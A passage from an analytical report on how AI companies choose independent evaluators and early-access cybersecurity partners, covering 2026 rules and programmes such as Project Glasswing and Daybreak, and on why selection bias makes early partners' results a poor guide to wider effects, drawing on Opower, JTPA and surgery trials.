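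The main weakness of using several teams is that it takes people who are in short supply. Each extra team needs access, supervision and time with the company's staff just before a release. Agreement between teams can also be weaker evidence than it seems if they share donors and methods.

The last option is to let researchers choose themselves. A law or a company's promise would prevent the company from suing anyone who tested a model in good faith and published the results, or closing their accounts. Nobody would need an invitation, and a company couldn't avoid a hostile expert. But this mostly works after release, too late to affect the decision to release the model. Uninvited researchers also can't see how a company trains its models or uses them internally.

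These arrangements address different problems. A pooled fund addresses the evaluator's financial dependence on the company, and a lottery addresses the reward for leniency. Only a legal power to demand access addresses an evaluator's fear that the company won't invite it back. In Gujarat, plants already had to submit to an audit or risk closure before the researchers changed anything. Most AI companies have no comparable duty, so an outside body that appointed their evaluators would first need a way to secure access for them.

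### The rules in December 2026

Official rules and commitments mostly leave the choice with the company. The table shows the main ones in Europe and the United States.

| Rule or commitment | Legal force | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The company |
| The Commission's own evaluations under the AI Act | Binding, with detailed rules drafted in March 2026 | The Commission |
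| White House accord | None | Each company |
| US government reviews of advanced models | Voluntary | The government, if the company takes part |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding on auditors, with no duty on companies to have an audit | The company, from a state register |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing them. Companies may follow the Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply with the rules.

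Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm and there is no other known difference that would make it materially more dangerous. It must also score no higher than the existing model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version of an existing one might.

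The other exception applies when a company looks for evaluators early and still fails to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A company that uses this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable because there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to offer them attractive terms.

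The code has separate rules for testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They must publish their criteria for judging applications. The European Commission text also bars them from retaliating legally or technically against these evaluators, who must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

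This promise comes closer than anything else in these rules to protecting uninvited researchers, but the company still decides which applicants to admit. The promise covers "independent external evaluators", so someone who tests a model through an ordinary customer account may not be able to rely on it.

The three qualifications in Appendix 3.5 cover skill, security and confidentiality, but none tests independence. The AI Office is now working on such a test. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. Evaluators would be scored on their qualifications and on their freedom from a company's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The office published a report on the workshop on 21 October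 but says its views may still change. Companies would still choose their own evaluators, but a poor score could make a convenient choice harder to defend.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. Under its draft rules of March 2026, it would consider an expert's ties to a company over the previous 12 months. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) objects that the draft omits research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards, and doesn't require experts to declare their conflicts of interest. The EU's medicines agency, by comparison, considers employment in the industry over the previous three years.

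Uuk would let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, as long as they had no current ties, because so few candidates are qualified. Even an appointing body with legal powers has to draw on the same small group.

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland reports that it has no legal weight.

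The accord does create an independent board committee at each company, which could make it harder for management to choose an auditor for its own convenience. The committee is to receive the external auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. That is a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so management at some companies may have chosen the auditor before the committee first meets.

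In American listed companies, the board's audit committee is legally responsible for appointing the financial auditor. The quoted text of the accord doesn't give the new committees a similar responsibility, but a company could. Directors still work for the company, but they have less reason to want a model to pass than the people who built it.

The federal government also reviews some advanced models itself. An order Trump signed in June required a framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the framework on time and prepared to brief companies, but would not comment on whether they would publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that briefing. A company left out of the briefing would have had to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

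California's two new AI auditing laws, signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors rather than the companies they audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. The 12-month rule would exclude some people who recently left the company, whereas AEF-1's question covers only those who "simultaneously" work for it.

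A second, voluntary tier will consist of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Companies don't have to use one, because neither law requires an audit. Other state laws can require one. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, and Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier companies from 2028.

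OpenAI supported both auditing laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. It has a point about the burden on evaluators, since one with a dozen staff can't easily meet different standards in every state.

California may go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year and, according to Mondaq, contemplates placing approved verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. If the state assigned these organisations, the companies would have embedded evaluators they had not picked. If companies could choose from the approved list, the least suitable candidates would be excluded, but companies would still have an incentive to choose the most lenient of the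 rest.

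## How early-access partners are chosen, and what readiness means

AI companies also choose which organisations may use a restricted model in their own work, and nobody expects these partners to be independent. The companies look for partners that will keep the model secure and put it to good use quickly. These partners would probably do better than most organisations with any new tool, so their results are hard to interpret.

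The largest programmes of 2026 are for cybersecurity, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

### Four aims and the partners that suit them

A company that mainly wants to limit misuse should look for partners with a verified identity, strong security and few people with access to the model. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the partner's own software is important.

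If the aim is to give defenders a head start on attackers, the importance of a partner's software matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Given that aim, a badly defended organisation may be a better choice than a well-defended one, because it has more flaws left to fix.

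A company that wants feedback needs a variety of partners. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) mentions learning from real-world use as one purpose of its programme. Novices could teach OpenAI things that experts can't, since an expert may work around a confusing feature without noticing that it is confusing.

AI companies rarely list winning customers as an aim of early access, but some take applications through their sales staff. On its *Fairwind Program* page, Google DeepMind tells organisations to apply through their Google Cloud account team. OpenAI is stricter about its most permissive models. Its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The best partner for winning customers is a large, famous company that will let the AI company use its name.

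A big bank suits most of these aims better than a rural water company, which suits little except the head start. This may be why the programmes share members. In April 2026 OpenAI named 17 participants, eight of them banks or investment firms, and called them "already world-renowned for enterprise security leadership". Five of the 17 were also among the 11 outside organisations that launched Anthropic's programme, so good results from both may be partly the work of the same security teams.

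### The main programmes

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was unwilling to release publicly without stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water and healthcare sectors. These new organisations had to meet security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

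Anthropic has since published detailed criteria for a separate route, which it describes in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 this programme has had three tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals as well as organisations. Applicants verify their identity and describe their security work, and organisations confirm basic controls such as multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
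- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. They need background checks and company-controlled devices, among other things, and can have up to 75 users. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

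These criteria are far more specific than anything the companies have published about how they choose evaluators. A rejected applicant can work out what was missing and reapply after seven days.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026. By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion probably favours firms that sell security to many customers.

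In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialised attack testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the Red tier's model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while the Blue tier's model completed 2.0%. The difference shows how much less often the Red model refuses, but not how much it helps its users. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, a limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days.

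Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September, after a smaller pilot. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reports that the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record, and partners may give only their internal security teams access to the model. Flynn writes that defenders can now produce patches in minutes that used to take weeks, but this is a general claim about the product rather than a result measured among the partners.

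Biology has similar programmes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, channels for reporting misconduct, and a named person who oversees access. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, is open to eligible business customers and has a separate plan only for academic laboratories at American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

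### The parts of readiness

A partner's readiness can raise what the partner would achieve without the model and change how much the model adds. For example, a strong security team will report more fixed flaws than a weak one even if the model helps both fix the same number of additional flaws.

The table divides readiness into five parts that a company could measure before admitting anyone. The last two columns are judgements, because none of these programmes seems to have published separate estimates for each part.

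| Part of readiness | Possible measure | Results without the model | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Certifications, flaws found in the past year | Higher | Usually higher, unless they have already found most of the flaws |
| Clean data and systems | Share of code with automated tests, a complete list of software in use | Higher | Findings are easier to check, but there may be fewer to make |
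| Security controls | Type of login, how often access keys change | Fewer break-ins | Little direct effect |
| Management support | Staff hours set aside, usual time from report to patch | Higher | Higher |
| Earlier use of AI | Months of use, flaws already fixed with AI | Higher | Could go either way |

Skilled staff matter partly because they can check the model's findings. In May, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received a Mythos analysis that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of work, they accepted one. A less experienced team might have spent days patching the other four.

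The partner's code also matters. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Glasswing partner, saw more false alarms from projects in languages such as C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves. It also got poor results from pointing the model at a large body of code. According to PC Gamer's *Web infrastructure company Cloudflare says Claude Mythos reasoning 'looks like the work of a senior researcher'*, the company got good results from a harness, software that splits the search into narrow tasks for several copies of the model and has a second agent filter the findings. Most hospitals, unlike Cloudflare, don't have engineers who can build one. Anthropic now offers its own harness to qualifying customers' security teams on request, which should make this skill less important.

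Companies check security controls most carefully, but these are probably the weakest predictor of how much a partner will gain. Changing an access key every week makes a stolen key less useful, but it doesn't help anyone find a flaw. However, an organisation with good controls is likely to have skilled staff and a decent budget, so a rule meant only to prevent misuse also selects for the other kinds of readiness.

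Management support has its clearest effect after the model has found flaws. Business customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than patching in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) largely because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Managers can also tell employees to set aside other work to patch flaws, which nobody can require of volunteers.

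Earlier use of AI is the hardest part of readiness to judge. Staff learn skills they can apply to the next model, but fewer easy gains are left for that model to find. Before the Mythos analysis, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl within about ten months. An organisation that had never used such tools might find far more flaws on its first day, if it had people who could deal with them.

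### What Glasswing's results can support

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about a month, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla, testing the same model, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

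Anthropic itself also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic projected from this that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious. The projection depends on the checked findings being typical of the rest, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which findings to check. But even if none of the other 4,450 were serious, there would still be 1,094 serious flaws.

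This is very good evidence that Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in software that people rely on. One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can do something in at least one setting, however carefully Anthropic chose the partner. Strong partners are the best ones to ask, because a weak team might fail because of its own limits rather than the model's.

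The results are much weaker evidence about what a typical organisation, such as a hospital, would gain. The partners had skilled staff, free credits and close contact with Anthropic. They probably also put more people on the search after the publicity in April, so some of the tenfold increase in how fast they found flaws may come from extra effort. The increase also applies to only "several" of the 50 partners, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the others.

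The open-source scan avoids part of this problem because the projects didn't have to apply or show that they were ready. But Anthropic's staff ran the model, and few people know it better. So the scan is useful evidence about how many flaws widely used code contains, but it doesn't show what the projects' maintainers would have found themselves.

Finding flaws is only part of making software safer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic says that details would help attackers until users have updated their software, and that most of the reports were too recent for patches to have appeared.

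Both reasons are sound, but they become less convincing with time. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, noted that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws then went about three months without an update. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic's totals around the start of September were 2,300 flaws reported, across all severities, and 421 known to be patched, or about 18%.

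### Why companies prefer ready partners

Choosing ready partners is still a reasonable way to start. A small group of well-secured organisations is easier to monitor and gives thieves fewer places to steal access from. Ready partners also waste less of the head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so spending half a year training an unprepared partner could have used up most of that head start.

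Partners can also protect people who never use the model. If Apple fixes a flaw in its phones, every owner who installs the update benefits, including the staff of a hospital that could never have qualified for Glasswing. For a programme meant to reduce harm quickly, the size of this benefit may matter more than whether the partners are typical.

Finally, skilled partners show AI companies and governments what the model can do at its best. Companies and governments need to know this before a wider release, because a skilled attacker might get equally good results from the model.

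### Organisations left outside

The benefit to outsiders doesn't reach software that no partner maintains, such as a water company's own control system. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools, compared with the about 200 organisations in Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were having a high share of their requests refused, as AI companies tried to keep the same abilities from attackers. *Policy Pulse* describes a 100-day effort by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, to help small water, healthcare and emergency services deal with AI-powered threats. These services may have the most to gain from a capable model, but they would have little to put on an application for early access.

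In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns only findings and suggested fixes (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It also promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. Customers need less skill to use a product like this, although someone still has to review and install every patch. Anthropic also needs to trust them less, because nobody outside the company can give the model instructions directly.

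Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, then waited for weeks. Someone else eventually ran the model and sent him a report with five findings, of which only one held up, and it was of low severity. In posts on his blog, including *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence it was significantly better than earlier AI tools.

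Stenberg acknowledged that he was judging one project and that the model might do better elsewhere. Curl is also an unusual test case, because its developers have spent decades looking for flaws and had already used several AI tools. His account and Cloudflare's can therefore both be accurate. Curl was in some respects more ready than most Glasswing partners, which is probably partly why it gained so little.

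In November Stenberg described a second case, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. A free Anthropic service had reported 45 security flaws in curl, all but one rated low severity. The maintainers accepted five (11%) as security flaws, fewer than they would have before they recently raised their bar for what counts as one. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so the suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Since 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, a company could describe the same scan as 91% or 11% accurate, depending on whether it counted all problems or only security flaws.

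Handling these reports takes a lot of work. In May curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours. Some other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A count of the flaws found leaves out this work, which falls largely on people who never joined the programme.

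### Testimonials

The companies often publish partners' praise beside test results, where readers can easily mistake it for another result. OpenAI's August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber reports several tests, including one on which the new model did worse than the general model it was built from. It then quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, who says the model needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to finish in several weeks of on-and-off attempts.

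That is interesting as a sign of what the model can do, but it leaves out how many tasks were tried, as does the praise for Astra from Harvey, the legal software company. SpecterOps also has a commercial interest, since OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists it among the partners that can build OpenAI's models into the services they sell.

Other statements contain no results. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), Intel's head of security research says that the company "looks forward to partnering with OpenAI". A partner who found the model useless probably wouldn't appear on such a page. OpenAI could fix much of this by asking every partner the same few questions after three months and publishing all the answers, including those from partners who stopped using the model.

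## How a selection effect differs from a programme effect

Even if OpenAI asked every partner the same questions and published all the answers, readers would not know how much of the partners' success came from the model. To find that out, someone has to estimate how well the same partners would have done without the model.

### The result nobody sees

The programme effect is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is an organisation's result with access to the model and Y₀ is its result over the same period without access. Only one of the two ever happens. If Anthropic admits a bank in June, we can observe Y₁ for that summer but not Y₀, and the reverse is true if Anthropic turns the bank away.

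The bank's record from the summer before is an imperfect substitute for Y₀ because other things change in a year, such as how many engineers the bank employs.

A bank that Anthropic turns away can still use public models, so Y₀, its outcome without access to the restricted model, includes whatever it achieves with those. The programme effect of the restricted model therefore shrinks when a rival releases a similar model to the public, even if the restricted model itself hasn't changed.

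### What a simple comparison contains

Since one of the two results is always missing, researchers use group averages. Suppose half the applicants to an early-access programme are ready, with skilled staff and well-kept code, and the other half are not. The table shows how many software faults an average organisation in each half would fix in a month.

| Applicants | Without the model (Y₀) | With the model (Y₁) | Programme effect |
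|---|---|---|---|
| Ready half | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Other half | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The company admits only the half of the organisations that are ready. Outsiders then see admitted organisations fixing 50 faults a month and excluded ones fixing 10, a difference of 40 in a simple comparison.

To find out what the 40 consists of, take the admitted organisations' average result without the model, subtract it once and add it back:

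average Y₁ of the admitted − average Y₀ of the excluded

= (average Y₁ of the admitted − average Y₀ of the admitted)

\+ (average Y₀ of the admitted − average Y₀ of the excluded)

The first bracket is the effect on the admitted, 50 − 30 = 20. The second is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed anyway, 30 − 10 = 20. The sum needs no assumptions because the 30s cancel, but each bracket on its own depends on the 30, which nobody observes. An outsider who knows only the total of 40 can't distinguish this programme from one where the model caused all of the difference or none of it.

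The effect on the admitted is still not the average effect over all eligible organisations, which is (20 + 5) ÷ 2 = 12.5. A textbook chapter, Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, derives a longer version of the formula that starts from this average:

simple comparison = average effect over all eligible + difference that would have existed anyway + share excluded × (effect on the admitted − effect the excluded would have had)

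In the example, 40 = 12.5 + 20 + 0.5 × (20 − 5), and the last term comes to 7.5.

A selection effect can also make a useful treatment look harmful. In an example from the same chapter, a perfect doctor knows whether each of ten cancer patients would live longer after surgery or chemotherapy, and chooses accordingly. The surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so surgery seems to shorten lives by 0.4 years. But the surgery patients would have lived only 2.6 years on average with chemotherapy, so surgery gave them an extra 4.4 years. An early-access programme that admitted the worst-defended hospitals first could look like a failure for the same reason.

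### Two separate errors

The 40 includes what the partners already had, so attributing all of it to the model overstates the programme's effect. The correct figure for those partners is 20.

The next wave of users consists of organisations that were not ready, and they can expect to gain 5. A reader who correctly estimates the first wave's gain at 20 might still expect the next wave to gain the same. This error is called site selection bias, which means assuming that effects at the places that agreed to a study also hold at places that did not.

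Either error can occur without the other. If the less ready organisations went from 10 faults to 30 with the model, they would gain as much as the ready ones, so the forecast for the next wave would be correct, but the simple comparison would still give 40 instead of 20. If they went from 30 to 35, the simple comparison would correctly give 20 for the admitted organisations, but the forecast for the next wave would still be four times the actual gain.

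Site selection bias arises when a site's chance of inclusion is correlated with the size of the effect there (*Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, 2022). Differences between partners and everyone else therefore don't necessarily cause it. Choosing partners for their engineers' skill, for example, probably causes more bias than choosing them only for their secure logins.

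The size of the admitted group also matters. The example assumes that half the applicants are ready, which is generous. If only 1% were ready, the average effect across everyone eligible would be 5.15, barely more than the gain for those who are unready. Project Glasswing's members were well under 1% of those that Anthropic thought would need such tools.

Using percentages reduces the second error somewhat. The ready half improves by 67% and the other half by 50%. Someone who applies the 67% to the 10 faults the next wave fixes now will predict a gain of about 7, which is much closer to the actual gain of 5 than a prediction of 20 is. But this requires knowing how many faults the next wave fixes now, and it works only when effects are roughly proportional to what an organisation already does.

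### What random assignment can fix

Suppose the company draws lots among the ready organisations and gives the model to half of them. The winners fix 50 faults a month and the losers fix 30. The difference of 20 is the true effect on ready organisations. The lottery removes the selection effect because the two groups would have fixed about the same number of faults without the model.

But the draw included no unready organisations, so the 5 can't be inferred from the data. The trial's estimate is unbiased for the places in it, but *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that nobody can use the experiment alone to diagnose the gap between those places and the wider population.

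Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, considers a treatment that could make things worse, such as a new lending policy at a small bank. Managers forecast its effects, and those who expect to gain are more willing to take part. A researcher can therefore repeat the experiment at one willing site after another and get the same biased answer each time. Ten lotteries among ready partners would produce ten estimates near 20, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the model adds 20 everywhere.

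Ahlin also shows that a good experiment can end up further from the overall average effect than a crude comparison. In a modified version of the example, the admitted organisations would go from 10 faults to 30, and the excluded ones from 20 to 25. The average effect over all eligible organisations is still 12.5. A lottery among the admitted correctly estimates the effect on them, which is 20, but the crude comparison gives 30 − 20 = 10, which is closer to the average. It is closer only because two errors partly cancel, and nobody could know in advance that they would.

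Ahlin concludes that an organisation that would have refused to join the trial has good reason to doubt that the result applies to it. For example, a hospital manager can have sound statistical grounds for doubting that a result from Cloudflare would hold at the hospital.

### Home energy reports

The best evidence on how large this error can be comes from an energy-saving programme run by Opower, an American company. Opower worked with electric utilities to send households a report comparing their electricity use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, along with tips for saving. By February 2013 the programme had run as 111 randomised trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined how well the first ten trials predicted the results of the next 101.

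The early trials predicted the later results poorly. Households in the first ten trials cut their electricity use by about 1.7%, while the later trials averaged 1.26%. Allcott had detailed data on 508,000 households from the early trials and used two standard methods to adjust for differences between the early and later sites. The adjusted predictions were still 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, or roughly a third and a half of the true figure. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

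One of the adjustments made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating save more, and the later sites had more of them, so the adjustment raised the forecast to about 1.9%. The household data did not include whatever made the later sites less responsive.

Some of the reasons turned up when Allcott compared the utilities:

- Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more.
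- Utilities often started with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to cut, and added others later.
- For-profit utilities mostly waited for proof that the reports worked, and their customers responded less.

A company's first results can be too good even if it doesn't cherry-pick. Only the choice of heavy users was a deliberate attempt to start where the reports would work best. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten and took whoever agreed, without knowing where the reports would do well.

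The utilities' known characteristics explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Allcott thinks hidden differences between sites account for at least some of the rest. Changes over time could also have contributed. The letters stayed much the same, and Allcott adjusted for how often households received them.

The trials also give little reason to expect crude comparisons to be right by luck. When Allcott estimated the early sites' savings without using the control groups, the results were far off. Applying trial results from other sites was more accurate than using a non-experimental estimate from the same site. However, Allcott's estimates were not the kind that Ahlin analyses.

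For early-access programmes, the direction of the Opower result is more useful than its size. Turning down the heating in response to a letter takes far less skill than dealing with a list of possible security flaws. Effects that depend heavily on the user's skill probably vary more between sites than Opower's did, so the first results could be further off. Nobody seems to have measured this for a restricted AI model.

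### Trials that admit only the skilled

Surgery provides a closer parallel to readiness criteria. Allcott recounts two large 1990s trials of an operation on a hardened neck artery. To take part, hospitals and surgeons needed experience with the operation and a record of few deaths. The trials found it relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled.

Researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients and hospitals, drugs might have been a better choice than the operation. The death rates alone don't prove this, because the other hospitals may have had sicker patients. But the trials had excluded the hospitals where the operation was most likely to go wrong, and doctors then performed it there.

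### The job-training centres that refused

In the late 1980s the American government set out to measure the effect of its job-training programme for poor people, run under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). It planned to take a random sample of the more than 600 training centres and draw lots among the applicants at each. But *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* (Heckman and Smith, 2000) reports that the evaluators had to approach over 200 centres to find 16 that would take part, even though the government paid nearly $1 million to cover the centres' costs.

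Centres mostly worried about the ethics and publicity of turning people away by lottery. Everyone involved locally also had to agree, including officials and the firms that provided the training. The researchers themselves excluded small centres. In its report on the first 18 months, the Department of Labor acknowledged that the researchers had also not recruited some centres with administrative difficulties, even though these might have been willing to take part. The report did not claim that the results held nationally.

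The experts who advised the department had accepted this in advance. Studies of an earlier training programme had used comparison groups that were not chosen at random, and their estimates for men ranged from small gains in earnings to large losses. The experts reasoned that there was no point in asking whether a result applied elsewhere until it was right for the sites in the study. This is a good argument for getting the result right at those sites first, but policymakers then have to remember that it may still not apply elsewhere.

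Congress does not seem to have worried about it. The trial found that training reduced young men's earnings and made little difference to young women's. In response, Congress cut the youth budget from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

Heckman and Smith tested how much the result depended on which centres took part. They drew 100,000 random sets of 15 centres from those that had enrolled young people, allowing the same centre to appear more than once. The loss for young men was statistically significant in only about 53% of the sets. For young women, the estimated effect was negative in 70% and positive in 30%. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the average centre had only 117 young men in the study, and formal tests could not rule out that the effect was the same at every centre.

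So the refusals show that the 16 centres were unusual, but not that their results were too high or too low. A centre that feared bad publicity might have trained people just as well as one that didn't. Selection is more worrying in AI companies' early-access programmes, because the company chooses among many interested organisations partly on their ability to use the model, which is much more closely connected to the effect than a fear of lotteries is.

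### When chosen sites gain less

Site selection bias can also make a programme look less effective than it is. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) studied Reading First, an American school reading programme. They estimated that a study in the kind of school districts that take part in evaluations would have put the programme's effect 0.10 standard deviations below its effect in the wider population. They compared participating districts with all districts, rather than early participants with late ones, so this is not quite the reverse of Opower.

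Other studies have found no clear bias in either direction. In English pilots of employment and welfare policies, *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* found that officials did not favour districts where the policy would probably work well. Ahlin cites research on a school nutrition programme where few sites agreed to an experiment, but the estimates showed little sign of bias. Opower's result is therefore not a general rule, though it is based on far more trials of a single programme than most researchers get.

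Early partners could gain less than later ones if they have already used other AI tools, as curl's maintainers have. Allcott makes a similar point about organisations willing to test new ideas, since they may already have adopted several others that work.

Early results can also prove too low because the product improves. Anthropic's later scanning service requires much less of its users than Mythos Preview did. If a simpler product let the less ready half of the applicants go from 10 faults to 35, the next wave would gain 25 rather than 5. That larger gain would be the effect of a different product, and would not mean that the first partners had been typical.

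### Attention, support and dropouts

A ready organisation that joins later may also gain less than the first partners did, even if it is just as skilled. Suppose each admitted organisation fixes 20 extra faults, 12 because of the model itself, 5 because the AI company's engineers help, and 3 because staff work harder knowing the company will publish the results. A later customer with the same skills but no help or publicity would fix only 12 extra faults, because the other 8 depended on how the company treated the first partners.

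Being watched can have a surprisingly large effect. For *The Hawthorne effect and energy awareness* (2013), Schwartz, Fischhoff and colleagues sent households five postcards reminding them that they were in a study of electricity use. The postcards offered no advice or reward. According to Scientific American's *Being Monitored Motivates Less Electricity Use*, these households used 2.7% less electricity, and the saving vanished when the study ended. That is about twice the average saving in Opower's trials, where most people didn't know they were being studied. Schwartz and colleagues note that researchers don't find this effect consistently, so we shouldn't assume it inflates every early result. But partners who expect to appear in an announcement have more reason to try hard than these households did.

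Extra support is harder to classify because it may be part of what the company offers. The 5 faults belong in the forecast if every later customer will also get an engineer's help, but not if only launch partners will. A similar problem arose in an early experiment with neighbour comparisons. Researchers delivered them by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the savings were three to six times larger than in even the first ten Opower trials. The larger savings could be due to the personal delivery, the wealthy suburb or both.

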